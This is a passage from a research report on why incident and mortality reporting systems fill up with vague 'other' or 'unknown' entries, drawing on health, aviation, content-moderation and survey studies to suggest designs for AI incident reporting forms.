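Finland checks death certificates most thoroughly. Medical examiners there review every certificate and return uninformative ones to the doctor with written instructions for correcting them. Doctors can also phone for advice. About 10% of Finnish deaths have a garbage code, less than half the share in Norway. Finland also carries out many more forensic autopsies when the cause is unclear, so the reviews are unlikely to be the only reason for the low share.

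### What carries over to AI incidents

An AI database could also rank vague answers by how much they could mislead. "AI incident, type unknown" might be anything from a deepfake scam to a robot accident, so it resembles a level 1 code. "Synthetic media, type not specified" is closer to level 4. Follow-up questions should start with the broader reports, even if there are more of the narrower ones.

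Efforts to reduce vague entries may be able to focus on a few common codes. In Norway, five codes accounted for more than a third of all uses of garbage codes. *ANACONDA* describes software that sorts a country's recorded causes of death into usable, unusable and poorly specified, and identifies the codes that doctors misuse most often. An AI incident database could run a similar check on its categories.

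The layout of the death certificate is also worth copying. About a quarter of the garbage-coded deaths in the Norwegian study had a more informative code elsewhere on the certificate, because it records a chain of events and not just one cause. If an AI incident form had separate fields for the harm, what the system did and the suspected cause, a coder could use the other answers when one was vague.

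Other parts of the mortality system depend on conditions that AI reporting lacks. Norway knew of 253,343 deaths between 2018 and 2023, so it could count the 5,117 that had no certificate. An AI database cannot calculate how complete it is, because nobody knows how many AI incidents occur. Completeness was the most important factor in the simulations by Phillips and colleagues. Doctors also tend to have less at stake when they fill in a death certificate than when they choose a diagnosis code that affects a hospital's payment, and less than a company has when it reports on its own product.

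Of these methods, redistribution transfers least well to AI incident reporting. In the CyberTipline data, 3.6% of the AI-related reports that explain how someone used AI involve users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. Proportional redistribution would move about 7,000 of the 200,000 unexplained reports to that category and double its total. But this assumes that companies leave out the explanation equally often for every kind of use, and there is no reason to think they do.

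Most causes of death are also already known, and new diseases such as Covid-19 are rare. New kinds of AI failure and misuse appear much more often. Redistribution would assign the first cases of a new kind to familiar categories, so the totals would no longer include the "other" entries that might have prompted somebody to read the reports.

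## Why do reporters choose vague categories?

People who report their own mistakes usually have more at stake than a doctor certifying a death. Some vague answers come from missing facts or a bad form, but reporters also give them to protect themselves, and a better list of categories would do little to prevent that.

### How often do hospital staff choose "other"?

*Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports* (Wang, Coiera and colleagues, 2017) repeats a finding that 25% of the reports in an American system were labelled "miscellaneous" or "other". The figure comes from one year of voluntary reports at a single university hospital, so it is not a national estimate. The researcher who read those reports closely could replace the vague labels with specific incident types, and judged that the list of categories generally worked well. Staff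 sometimes chose badly because they lacked time or information.

Hua and Gong's *Developing a User-centered Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting System* appears to describe the same system, at the University of Missouri. After they removed duplicate and invalid reports from a year's total of 5,654, 958 (32.8%) of the remaining 2,919 were "miscellaneous". Even after laborious work by hand, they found these too unclear to analyse in depth. Different filtering could explain the gap between 25% and 33%. The disagreement about whether anyone could recover the real incident types matters more, because it affects whether a hospital can fix vague reports later or has to prevent them.

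National figures are higher. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, combines voluntary reports from across the country. According to its *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2023* (2023), "Other" was the most common event type from 2013 to 2022, and its yearly share ranged from 43.0% to 59.4%. (The counts printed beside the 43.0% figure work out at 47.2%, so either the percentage or the counts must be wrong.) *Top 10 Patient Safety “Other” Event Subcategories*, from American Data Network, a company that collects such reports, gives a similar share of 43% over four years among the company's own members. Neither source is a representative sample of hospitals.

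Reporters may not be responsible for many of the national "Other" entries. Hospitals use their own software and categories, so their reports have to be converted to the federal format. AHRQ explains that some events had a suitable federal category but were put in "Other" during conversion because the hospital's system lacked compatible fields. A nurse could therefore have filed a specific report that became vague when it was converted. Training nurses would not help with this problem, or with the "Other" entries that concerned administrative matters and did not belong in the database.

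Answers about contributing factors are even vaguer. In 691,719 reports, the reporter knew of a contributing factor and gave a valid answer, but 81.4% of those answers were "other". Only about 6% of all events in the database have a named factor, such as communication or staff qualifications. For near misses, three-quarters of the answers about what prevented the harm were "unknown".

Broad categories can be just as large as those labelled "other". In Pennsylvania, "complication of procedure, treatment or test" accounted for 55.4% of serious events in 2025, according to the state's Patient Safety Authority (2026). That category could include both a surgical injury and a bad reaction to a scan, which have different causes and remedies. Press Ganey, a company that analyses hospital data, found that "other care management" made up 29.39% of serious safety events and attributed this to overuse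 of a catch-all.

### Why "other" is the easy choice

Many incidents fit more than one category. Wang and colleagues found that about 30% of the Australian reports they studied could relate to several types, as could 62% of the reports about patient identification. For example, a nurse who sticks one patient's label on another patient's specimen has made both a documentation error and an identification error. If the form accepts only one answer, the nurse has no good way to choose between them.

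People disagree even about what familiar words mean. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 446 staff from seven hospitals watched videos of patients and decided whether each had fallen. They reached no consensus on five of the 14 scenarios and were less likely to count a fall if the patient landed on something higher than the floor. A definition of "fall" therefore has to cover such borderline cases.

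Adding categories can make things worse. Gong's *Challenges and Opportunities of Patient Safety Event Reporting* describes how organisations add subcategories to an established list without a system, until the categories overlap and confuse reporters. American Data Network has added 33 subcategories for "Other" events to its software. These should help if each describes a distinct and common event, but a busy nurse may find 33 more options hard to search.

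Time is another obstacle. Hua and Gong counted at least 42 mouse clicks to report a patient's fall in the Missouri system, which also had free-text boxes that accepted up to 6,000 characters. They built a prototype with closed questions and default answers, such as "nurse" for the reporter's profession. It still took 35 to 49 clicks or more, so it mainly reduced how much reporters had to type and remember. Three doctoral students in computer science tested the prototype for design faults, so the test could not show whether nurses would choose "miscellaneous" less often.

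The federal format may even encourage vague answers. Choosing "fall" or "medication" opens further questions, but choosing "other" does not, so if a hospital copied the format directly, tired staff could finish sooner by selecting "other". AHRQ does not report whether anyone does this, but it would be sensible to assume that some people will, and to ask at least as many follow-up questions after "other" as after a specific answer.

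Often the reporter does not know the cause. Thomas, Schultz and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the limits of safety reporting systems in health care*, examined 487 Australian reports of mix-ups between patients, all with the main database fields complete. They could classify what had happened, such as a drug given to the wrong person, in every report, and how staff had discovered the error in 59.1%. Only 52 reports (10.7%) contained enough detail to classify the type of human error behind the mix-up, such as a momentary lapse or a bad decision. Records of AI incidents also describe what happened more often than they explain the cause.

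Staff who do know more may see little reason to write it down. Gong's review of reporting systems found none that gave reporters useful feedback or had features to help people learn from mistakes. He also describes fears of embarrassment, reputational damage and job loss. These explanations are plausible, but most of the studies behind them are qualitative and do not show how much each cause contributes to the share of reports marked "other".

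One response is to have reviewers classify events, rather than reporters. *Towards the creation of a flexible classification scheme*, which is about laboratory and blood transfusion reports, points out that any employee of a health system may file a report, so making everyone classify events consistently is impractical. Reviewers who see many reports can classify events better, if the reporters have described them well enough.

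### Do reporters understate harm?

Fear of blame may affect the severity field more than the event type, because a high rating can trigger an investigation. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* (Hope, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studied reports from England and Wales about injectable drugs for people dying outside hospital. Of a random sample of 1,000 of the 20,958 reports that staff had marked "no harm", 388 met the study's inclusion criteria. In 107 of those (28%), the narrative described harm to the patient or family.

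Most of the harm was mild, but one patient died soon after receiving 15 mg of an antipsychotic drug instead of 1.5 mg. The researchers judged that the incident had hastened the death. The narrative mentioned both the error and the death, yet the severity field was marked "no harm".

The form was part of the cause, because its definitions of harm did not explicitly include psychological harm, which 43 of the 107 reports described. The missing definition cannot explain the rating in at least 64 reports, or 16% of the sample.

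But the study looked only at reports with the lowest harm rating, which a second reader could confirm or raise but not lower. It could therefore find only understated harm, even if reporters chose ratings partly at random. Some randomness is likely. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, gave nine scenarios to 287 nurses at two hospitals and found little agreement on the degree of harm (a kappa of 0.21). Two members of Hope's team reached 0.79 using detailed definitions, which suggests that definitions and practice help, although the two figures come from different tests.

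Patients also tend to rate harm higher than staff do. *Getting the whole story* compared patients' complaints with staff reports of the same events in England, and found that patients gave the higher rating for 59.6% of the events. This doesn't clearly show that staff hid harm, because people who suffered more may be more likely to complain, and hospitals may revise the staff rating after an investigation.

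Severity ratings can be wrong even after a manager approves them. Wang and colleagues used ratings that trained local managers had checked, but still found 18 patient deaths outside the most serious category. A reader looking for serious incidents should therefore search the narratives too, because filtering for that category would have missed all 18.

### When a vague reason suits the company

A vague label is more likely to reflect a policy when a company files millions of reports automatically than when a nurse categorizes one incident at a time, because the company decides in advance which label its software will use. The best evidence comes from social media companies' reports on their decisions to remove or restrict content. These decisions are not AI incidents, but the reports show how companies fill in a compulsory form about their own conduct.

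The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain each content moderation decision to the affected user. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the explanation must be "clear and specific" and include the facts and the rule behind the decision. Platforms also send the explanation to a public database, but without the content it concerns. Researchers therefore depend heavily on one compulsory field, the category of violation.

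In the database's first years, one option was "scope of platform service". It covered restrictions related to age, geography, language, nudity, and goods or services the platform did not allow. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) studied the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, using 1.58 billion reports from March to October 2024. On average, the platforms used this category for 41.04% of their reports, compared with 42.68% soon after the database opened in September 2023.

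The average combines opposite changes. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used the category more, YouTube and Snapchat used it considerably less, and TikTok and Pinterest changed little. Since all eight had the same list, the list alone cannot explain these differences. Some of the differences could reflect changes in what each platform removed, but that is hard to check because the category is so broad.

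Two sudden increases in moderation show how much the choice of label matters. On 10 May 2024, TikTok suspended many accounts for operating outside the platform's intended use. The reports were so generic that Tessa and colleagues could not tell what had prompted the suspensions, or whether they were connected to the European elections a month later. On 11 September, LinkedIn removed many comments under the category "negative effects on civic discourse or elections". The comments were about 45 days old, which placed them in the election period. Tessa and colleagues could confidently link these removals to the elections because LinkedIn used this specific category.

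A vague reason appeals to companies because it is hard to prove wrong, fits almost any decision, and gives users and regulators less to dispute. Platforms also left most optional fields empty, and TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any.

Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) argue in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the design of the database is also at fault. Its 17 categories no longer include "scope of platform service", but they now include "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". This category's subcategories include nudity, age restrictions and forbidden goods, so it looks like the old category under a new name. They also overlap with specific categories such as protection of minors and unsafe products. Any breach of a platform's rules is a violation of its terms, so a company can truthfully choose the catch-all.

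The list also has gaps. Fourteen of the 17 categories describe harmful or illegal content, but platforms have many rules that are not about harm. A marketplace that suspends a seller for failing to verify their identity has no specific category to choose.

Ranucci and colleagues tested the list without a company's incentives by having a language model apply it to 447 policy documents from 31 online services. The catch-all made up 21.4% of the model's labels, more than any other category. But a human reader agreed with only 12% of the catch-all labels in a test sample, so the overlap in the official definitions is much stronger evidence against the list.

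They also cite an estimate that more than 99.8% of reports refer to the platform's terms rather than a law. They sometimes wrongly treat this as the share of reports in the catch-all category. The legal basis of a decision and the type of violation are separate fields, so a report can cite the platform's terms and still give "scams and fraud" as the category.

Ranucci and colleagues propose four changes:

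- a compulsory field for the kind of rule, such as harm, commerce, procedure or eligibility
- additional options for each type of service, on top of a common list
- making some optional fields compulsory
- definitions that no longer overlap

Clearer definitions are the easiest change and would make a vague choice harder to defend. A separate field for the kind of rule would add information that is now missing. Both remain proposals. LinkedIn's election reports show that a company could already be specific when it wanted to be, and companies that benefit from vagueness will probably look for the broadest option on any new list.

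### What breach notices leave out

American companies that lose personal data to hackers must usually notify the people affected. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that tracks these notices, found that roughly two-thirds of them in 2024 left out how the attack happened, up from less than half in 2020.

Fear of lawsuits is a likely reason. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often direct the response and may tell investigators not to put their findings in writing, in case the victims' lawyers obtain them. A company that follows this advice can end up with a poor record of its own breach, which is worse than keeping a good record private.

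The interviews show that the motive exists, but not how much of the increase it explains. State laws differ in what a notice must contain. California requires a general description of the breach if the company can give one when it sends the notice, whereas Massachusetts forbids companies from describing the nature of the breach in notices to residents. Some companies also send notices before they finish investigating, or learn of the breach from a supplier who tells them little.

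AI companies could face the same pressure if victims can use an incident report as evidence in court. Fields about cause, such as whether the company knew of a fault or had switched off a safeguard, would be the most sensitive, and other developers would also learn the most from them.

### What happens when specific answers pay

American hospitals have the opposite incentive when they bill Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Medicare pays a fixed amount for each hospital stay, based on the patient's diagnosis group. A hospital can move a pneumonia patient into a higher-paying group by naming certain bacteria as the cause or recording a complication.

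Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership*, measured how often hospitals billed pneumonia and similar infections under the highest-paying group. Between 1989 and 1996, that group's share of these cases rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals, 23 points at for-profit hospitals, and 37 points at hospitals that changed to for-profit ownership. Changes in patients' illnesses are unlikely to explain such large differences between the hospitals.

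Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, studied how hospitals responded to a 1988 change in Medicare's rules that made some complications more profitable to record. The more the extra payment for a better-paid group had grown, the more hospitals moved patients into it, and for-profit hospitals responded especially strongly. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more patients with those diagnoses.

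Both studies compare billing codes with financial incentives, and neither re-examined the patients. Some of the new detail was probably accurate and hospitals had just not bothered to record it, but the differences between owners suggest that some was exaggerated. A measure of the share of entries in catch-all categories would have counted all of it as an improvement.

Since April 2022, Medicare's software has also flagged certain unspecified codes on inpatient claims, mostly where the hospital has not recorded which side of the body was affected. The hospital must then look for a more specific code in the patient's records. If it cannot find one, it can still submit the claim with a standard remark that it could not obtain the information or that the doctor was clinically unable to determine the side.

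This is a much safer incentive than paying for detail. An auditor can check the side of the body against the patient's records, and a hospital that does not know it can honestly say so. The two remarks also separate unavailable facts from unattainable ones. An AI form could use the same check for facts such as the model version, but using it for the cause of a failure would be risky because a reporter could easily guess and few people could contradict them.

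Rewarding the number of reports is no safer, as Amazon's million false alarms showed. An incentive improves the data only if someone can check the answers it produces.

### Does confidentiality buy candour?

If reporters avoid specific answers because they fear punishment, a regulator can reduce that risk. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, has done this since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on its behalf. NASA cannot punish pilots, so they can describe their mistakes to it without confessing to the FAA.

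A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA's analysts may call the pilot for more detail, then remove the pilot's name and return the identifying part of the form. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record the violation but will normally waive the fine or suspension. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the past five years.

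Such protection can greatly increase the number of reports. After Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting in aviation in 2001, its air traffic controllers filed nearly 1,000 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Legal protection, confidentiality and a duty to report were all introduced together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

However, more reports are not necessarily more detailed reports. An American pilot gets the same protection for a vague report as for a thorough one. The phone call from an analyst seems a more direct way to get detail, and confidentiality makes it easier for the pilot to answer frankly. Gong cites evidence from hospitals that compulsory reporting without confidentiality discourages front-line staff from reporting, but that evidence is also about whether staff report rather than how precise their reports are.

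Federal law protects the reports that American hospitals share through the patient safety network, and the network publishes only data that do not identify anyone. Yet around half of the events are categorized as "Other". Confidentiality does not help when the reporter lacks a suitable category, does not know the cause, or uses software that cannot transfer the answer.

Confidentiality can create catch-all categories. AHRQ merged specific contributing factors into broader ones before publishing them, because small numbers might have revealed who was involved. For example, it combined problems with the availability, accuracy and legibility of data into one category called "data". AHRQ also left out all the reports in its newer format, partly because they did not yet meet the rules for publishing non-identifiable data. Rare events are the easiest to trace to the people involved, so this kind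 of protection removes detail about the cases most likely to be new.

How well outsiders can scrutinize incident reports depends on which details they can see. NASA publishes many of the reports it receives, but without the names of pilots or airlines. Other pilots can learn from the mistakes, but a journalist cannot use the reports to find out whether one airline has more problems than another, and no one outside NASA can check the story with the pilot. These limits are reasonable for reports about individuals' honest mistakes, which people might not submit without anonymity.

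The case for protecting companies is weaker than the case for protecting pilots, who risk their careers by admitting errors. AI developers also have a commercial interest in hiding how their products compare with others. Companies may still need some protection before they will explain a failure frankly, and California's SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests. But the public could still see the type of harm, the product and the share of answers marked "other" or "unknown", while only the regulator sees the technical cause and employees' names.

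## Does making fields mandatory produce better information?

If reporters leave fields blank because it is quicker or safer, database operators can make the form reject blanks. This usually produces more complete records, but it is harder to establish whether they are more accurate, because many studies count completed fields and few check whether the answers are correct.

### What a required field can and cannot do

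The simplest argument for required fields is that people forget to record things. *Audit of electronic operative documentation in interventional radiology* checked doctors' notes on image-guided procedures for 14 items, including consent and follow-up plans. After the hospital moved from paper to electronic records, only four items appeared in more than 80% of the notes. After it introduced an electronic form with predefined fields, 12 did. This is evidence for including a field for each item, whether or not the field is mandatory.

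Required fields also make reports comparable, because everyone answers the same questions, and they show when information is missing. Coders for the Agent Incident Registry had to record when a source described no safeguards, which is the only reason readers know that most of its sources describe none.

The argument against mandatory fields is that reporters who don't know the answer may guess, choose the first plausible item on the list or abandon the report. Guesses distort the counts most for rare categories. Suppose that 15% of reporters don't know what caused an incident, and each picks at random from eight causes. A cause responsible for 1% of incidents would then appear in 2.7% of reports (0.85 × 1% + 15% ÷ 8), and more than two-thirds of those reports would be guesses.

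### Does a "don't know" option lose real answers?

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer response options such as "no opinion". Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys and found that the least educated people were most likely to choose a "no opinion" option. They argued that offering the option encourages people to avoid the mental work of answering, a habit called satisficing. In their data, it reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest. Many survey organisations now leave it out.

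In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) retested this advice online with 4,810 Americans. Everyone could skip any of eight policy questions, but only a randomly chosen half could also answer "don't know". In that half, 15% of responses were "don't know" or a skip. The other half skipped a question only 10 times out of 19,240. Letting people leave a field blank is therefore a poor substitute for offering an explicit "don't know", at least in an online form like this one.

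Some of the extra answers were evidently guesses. A question about the estate tax, which few people understand well, drew the most "don't know" responses (38.5%). The survey later repeated this question without a "don't know" option, and one participant wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid". People who weren't offered the option were also less confident in their answers, particularly about the estate tax.

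The totals changed less than this suggests. Among people who gave an opinion, the balance between support and opposition moved by about one percentage point on average, which could be chance. The balance moved much more among those who knew least about politics. For example, 39% of those in this group who gave an opinion wanted to keep the estate tax when "don't know" was available, compared with about half when it was not. But on three of the eight questions, this group did not shift as random guessing would predict.

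Forced answers can therefore distort the figures for people who know little, even when the overall figures are almost right. On an AI incident form, those people might be victims and bystanders.

Most questions on an incident form ask for facts rather than opinions, which strengthens the case for an opt-out. A fraud victim who doesn't know which tool cloned a voice can't work it out by thinking harder. Elkjær and Wlezien cite research on factual questions in which "don't know" answers mostly reflected ignorance rather than evasion. They also cite a study in which a "don't know" option let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration. A company that had switched off a safeguard could similarly choose "unknown" to avoid admitting it. It seems reasonable to accept "unknown" readily for facts that a reporter may never have had, and to question it when the answer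 should be in the company's own records.

The order of the options may also affect the answers, because a reporter who takes the first plausible option will favour those near the top. In the American experiment, the survey software shuffled "support" and "oppose" but always put "don't know" last. Designers could do the same with a short list of incident types, but shuffling a long list would make it harder to search.

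### Does forcing an answer make people quit or lie?

In *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys*, Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015) invited students at two German universities to answer about 100 questions on relationships and sex. They randomly assigned 625 participants to three versions of the survey.

| | Free to skip | Forced to answer | Forced, but with "prefer not to answer" |
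|---|---|---|---|
| Quit before the end | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Admitted to dishonest answers | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| Failed an attention check | 12.5% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Average number of questions without a real answer | 1.3 | 0 | 1.7 |

The randomised groups do not show that forced answering makes more people quit, although the paper concludes that it does. It bases this on 80 people in the forced group who tried to skip a question and saw an error message. Of these, 35% quit, compared with 9% of a group that included everyone in the forced group who never tried to skip a question. These two groups probably already differed in their willingness to answer.

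*Forced‐response in online surveys* (Stieger, Reips and Voracek, 2007) found that forcing people to answer substantially increased dropout among visitors to a University of Vienna student website, though the study was not a fully randomised experiment. A later experiment, *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior* (Sischka, Décieux and Mergener, 2020), found that forced answers led to more dropout and shorter responses to open-ended questions. Several studies of survey panels found no effect on dropout, perhaps because panel members wanted the reward for finishing.

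A company with a legal duty to report cannot close the form without submitting it, so abandoned forms are mainly a danger for voluntary schemes. Shorter free text could be a problem in both voluntary and mandatory schemes, because a coder needs the narrative to correct a vague or mistaken field.

The most useful result from the German experiment is that the fewest people admitted to dishonesty when they could choose "prefer not to answer". Very little information was lost, as people given this option left fewer than two questions in 100 without a real answer. The measure relies on people truthfully reporting their dishonesty, and it excludes those who quit before reaching the question. The topic was also unusually personal, though a question about one's own mistake at work may feel just as uncomfortable.

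### Are compulsory fields in health records accurate?

Antibiotic prescriptions are a good test of compulsory fields, because researchers can compare the reason a doctor selected with their notes. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* (Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies of ways to get prescribers to record why they were giving a drug. In one study, 179 of 200 prescriptions lacked the necessary approval before the field became compulsory, and none did afterwards. But only two of the 21 studies tested how such changes affected the accuracy of the recorded reasons.

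Later evidence is encouraging. In May 2022, 12 walk-in clinics in Tennessee began requiring a reason for every antibiotic. Oertli, Staub and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders on accurate tracking*, found that the reason matched the clinician's notes in 95.2% of 644 visits. A year earlier, diagnosis codes had matched the notes in 83.3% of visits. The new field's advantage is convincing because the codes had an easier test: a visit could have several codes, and only one had to match. However, the same clinicians filled in the field and wrote the notes, so the study shows that they were consistent but doesn't show whether their diagnoses were right.

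The field did worst on uncommon diagnoses. Of the 31 mismatches, 14 involved conditions that the researchers had grouped as "other" because few patients had them, such as appendicitis and tick-borne illness. Another six involved antibiotics given to prevent an infection. The clinics had based their list on the diagnosis codes that most often accompanied antibiotics. A list of AI failures based on past incidents would probably also work poorly for uncommon failures, and making the field mandatory would not fix that.

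Checking completed entries can show which categories cause errors. In *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field* (2023), Papanikolla, Bursua and colleagues examined 350 prescriptions at a Chicago medical centre and found 26 problems. In ten, the prescriber had chosen "other" and typed a correct reason, although the list already had a suitable option. Eight more came from a confusing label, "genital tract infection", which staff had selected for patients with urinary infections. The centre replaced that label and split another category in two, but only after the check, so the effect of these changes on accuracy is unknown.

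A high share of "other" can also reflect honest reporting. At a different hospital, prescribers chose it for 41% of antibiotic orders, usually because the true reason was not on the list. The list contained only uses that were appropriate for each drug under the hospital's guidelines. According to Feather and colleagues, the odds that a reason was accurate were about a quarter as high when prescribers picked it from the list as when they typed it. Some may have picked an approved reason to avoid explaining an unapproved one. Removing "other" would have made the hospital's records tidier but probably less accurate.

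Typed answers can fail as well. In another study from the review, accuracy fell with each reason added to a drug's list. The researchers blamed wrong selections and nonsense typed into the free-text box, which prescribers described as a way around the approval system. Prescribers also said that junior doctors often copied out orders without knowing what the drug was for. Those doctors could not have given the right answer on any version of the form without asking a colleague.

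Other health records show how a compulsory field can be complete and unreliable:

- In Thailand, health workers often left an area's malaria risk category blank on paper forms because it was irrelevant to their work. *Effectiveness of Implementation of Electronic Malaria Information System* found that the electronic version was 100% complete, probably because of editing during data entry, but that the paper and electronic values often disagreed.
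- At an Adelaide hospital, Bills, Bessen and colleagues (2026), in *Can routinely collected electronic medical record (EMR) data support hospital resource allocation?*, found that mandatory fields often held inaccurate or generic answers. Staff had recorded some residents of aged-care homes as coming from private homes.
- Staff interviewed for *Management information systems for community based interventions to improve health* complained that mandatory fields had removed the difference between "no" and "not answered".

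Compulsory fields may also draw effort away from optional ones. *Data missingness in the Michigan NEMSIS (MI-EMSIS) dataset* reports that in ambulance records, the required fields for age, gender and race were missing or invalid about 18% of the time, compared with 53% for the optional allergies field and 68% for current medication, also optional. Interviewees said that crews often entered the "bare minimum" needed to submit a report. A patient's age is easier to find out than their medication, so the requirement cannot explain the whole gap, but the findings suggest that an optional field for the cause of an AI incident would often be empty.

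Making every field mandatory can work if reporters are committed enough. A muscular dystrophy registry described in *The Muscular Dystrophy Association's neuroMuscular ObserVational Research Data Hub (MOVR)* has more than 250 required fields, and clinics still completed 91% of the forms. Those clinics had agreed to contribute to research, whereas a company reporting its own failure has less reason to take such care.

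### Common fields in European aviation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) has applied to civil aviation since November 2015. Airlines and other organisations report safety events to their national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency, which pass the data to a shared European database. An annex, the *List of requirements applicable to the mandatory and voluntary occurrence reporting schemes*, requires an entry in every common field. Authorities may enter "unknown" if the reporter has not supplied the information, but they should avoid this where possible and add the answer later.

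The European Commission's official evaluation, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020), credits the regulation with improving the completeness and quality of reports, but its evidence for this is weak. It does not give the share of fields marked "unknown" or compare the accuracy of reports before and after 2015. Its evidence is mostly about quantity and procedure, and is good evidence that countries can agree on common fields and collect many reports. The database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019. Most countries and organisations had introduced standard data entry and quality checks, although some organisations had no formal checking process.

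The evaluation also found a drawback to detailed forms. Some countries complained that collecting and processing reports took so much work that they had little time left to analyse them. An AI regulator with a small staff could easily end up in the same position.

Despite all the required fields, most countries did not record whether a report was compulsory or voluntary. The European Commission therefore found it hard to judge how well organisations were meeting their legal duty to report.

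### Ways to let reporters admit uncertainty

A form can require a response to every question and still let people say they don't know. Survey researchers have tested one approach, letting people skip a question and then politely asking again. Décieux and colleagues cite an experiment in which this produced the highest response rates, whereas a visible "prefer not to answer" option led to more missing data and often made the answers less reliable. In another study they cite, a reminder immediately after the missed question worked much better than one at the end of the survey. Norway's electronic death certificates use a similar message for ill-defined diagnoses.

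These results are hard to reconcile with the lower dishonesty in the German experiment, where the opt-out was always visible. A compromise would be to show the opt-out only after someone tries to skip the question, which Décieux and colleagues mention but did not test. This approach might miss people who would rather guess than skip, as nearly everyone in the American survey apparently did when "don't know" was unavailable.

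People choose "don't know" for many reasons besides ignorance. *Scale sensitive response behavior* includes among them failure to understand the question, mixed feelings and satisficing (giving a good-enough answer to save effort). A single "unknown" option is therefore likely to become another catch-all category. An incident form could instead offer separate options for "not known yet", "cannot be known" and "no category fits".

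Software security already makes part of this distinction. The US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, has one label for a flaw whose type is outside its list and another for a flaw with too little information to classify. The wider list of weakness types it draws on also discourages the use of some very broad types, so it addresses over-broad categories as well as those labelled "other". The programme that assigns identification numbers to these flaws publicly recognises organisations that regularly supply a weakness type, which rewards them for filling in the field but not necessarily for filling it in correctly. These are examples from practice rather than controlled tests, and none of the survey or health studies above compared a single "unknown" option with several more precise options.

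An incident form could let reporters rate their certainty by marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown. *Using linked electronic health records to report healthcare-associated infections* describes a hospital form whose fields were all optional, including one for how certain staff were about the source of a bloodstream infection. Staff gave a source in 70.4% of 595 cases and filled in the certainty field in 72.9%, so people will use such a field. These figures do not show whether answers marked certain were more often correct.

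Self-rated certainty may be a poor way to detect guesses. In the American survey, 79% of people who gave an opinion on the estate tax said they were fairly or extremely sure of it, even though well over a third of those offered a "don't know" option chose it. It might be better to ask what an answer is based on, such as a system log, a witness or an inference, because a reviewer can check that.

Requiring an explanation for "other" has some support from practice. In the ten Chicago cases where prescribers chose "other" unnecessarily, a reviewer could identify the right category from the typed reason. The nonsense text in the study of drug approvals shows that someone also has to read the explanations. Neither study randomly assigned prescribers to forms with and without the requirement.

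Allowing more than one answer could reduce the need for "other". Clinicians consulted for *Adverse Drug Event Reporting From Clinical Care* were unwilling to use forms that forced them to enter inaccurate information, for example by allowing only one symptom when several were relevant. The researchers let them select several outcomes. The clinicians also wanted a general free-text box, though they recognised that structured answers are easier to analyse.

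Software could read the narrative and propose a category before the reporter chooses one. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* (Alfred, 2024) presents a design for a hospital form that shows the two most likely event types and highlights the words behind each suggestion. In a test on 126 past reports, the best classifier's top category was correct for 75.4%, and one of its top two was correct for 84.9%.

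Those figures cover only the seven most common of the hospital's 25 event types. A classifier trained this way could not suggest the other 18, or a type that did not yet exist. Staff did not use the form to file real reports, so it is unclear whether they would consider the suggestions or simply accept the top one. Today's language models would probably classify the reports more accurately, but a hurried reporter could still accept a wrong suggestion.

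Reporting rules can require a short first report and later updates. European aviation organisations have 30 days to send the authorities a preliminary analysis and three months from the first report to send the final one, with extensions if they can justify them. Many in the industry told the European Commission that 30 days was too short, but the Commission found no evidence that organisations generally missed the deadline. The arrangement is workable, though its evaluation did not test whether the final analyses replaced many "unknown" entries. As with NHTSA's crash reports, a two-stage process can improve a record only if someone has to return to it.

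A user may know what a chatbot wrote, but only the developer knows which version wrote it. Wei and Heim point to MedWatch, the American scheme for reporting problems with medicines, which has separate formats for different groups of reporters. An AI scheme could require each group to answer only the questions it can reasonably be expected to answer. Making the model version a mandatory field for developers would then produce information without prompting victims to guess.

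## Can audits and later recoding recover what a report left out?

Someone else can later assign a vague report to a better category if the narrative contains the missing fact. If the reporter knows the fact but left it out of the report, someone has to ask for it, inspect the reporter's records or threaten a penalty. If nobody recorded the fact, it probably can't be recovered.

One report can have all three problems. Suppose a hospital files a report under "other" after a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug. The narrative may name the drug, and the hospital's IT department may know which version of the software was running. But if the system did not save the doctor's question, nobody can recover its exact wording.

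### Deaths filed under other headings

In MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, the reporter chooses whether to label an event a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other". The FDA requires the "death" label if nobody knows why the patient died or the device might have played a part.

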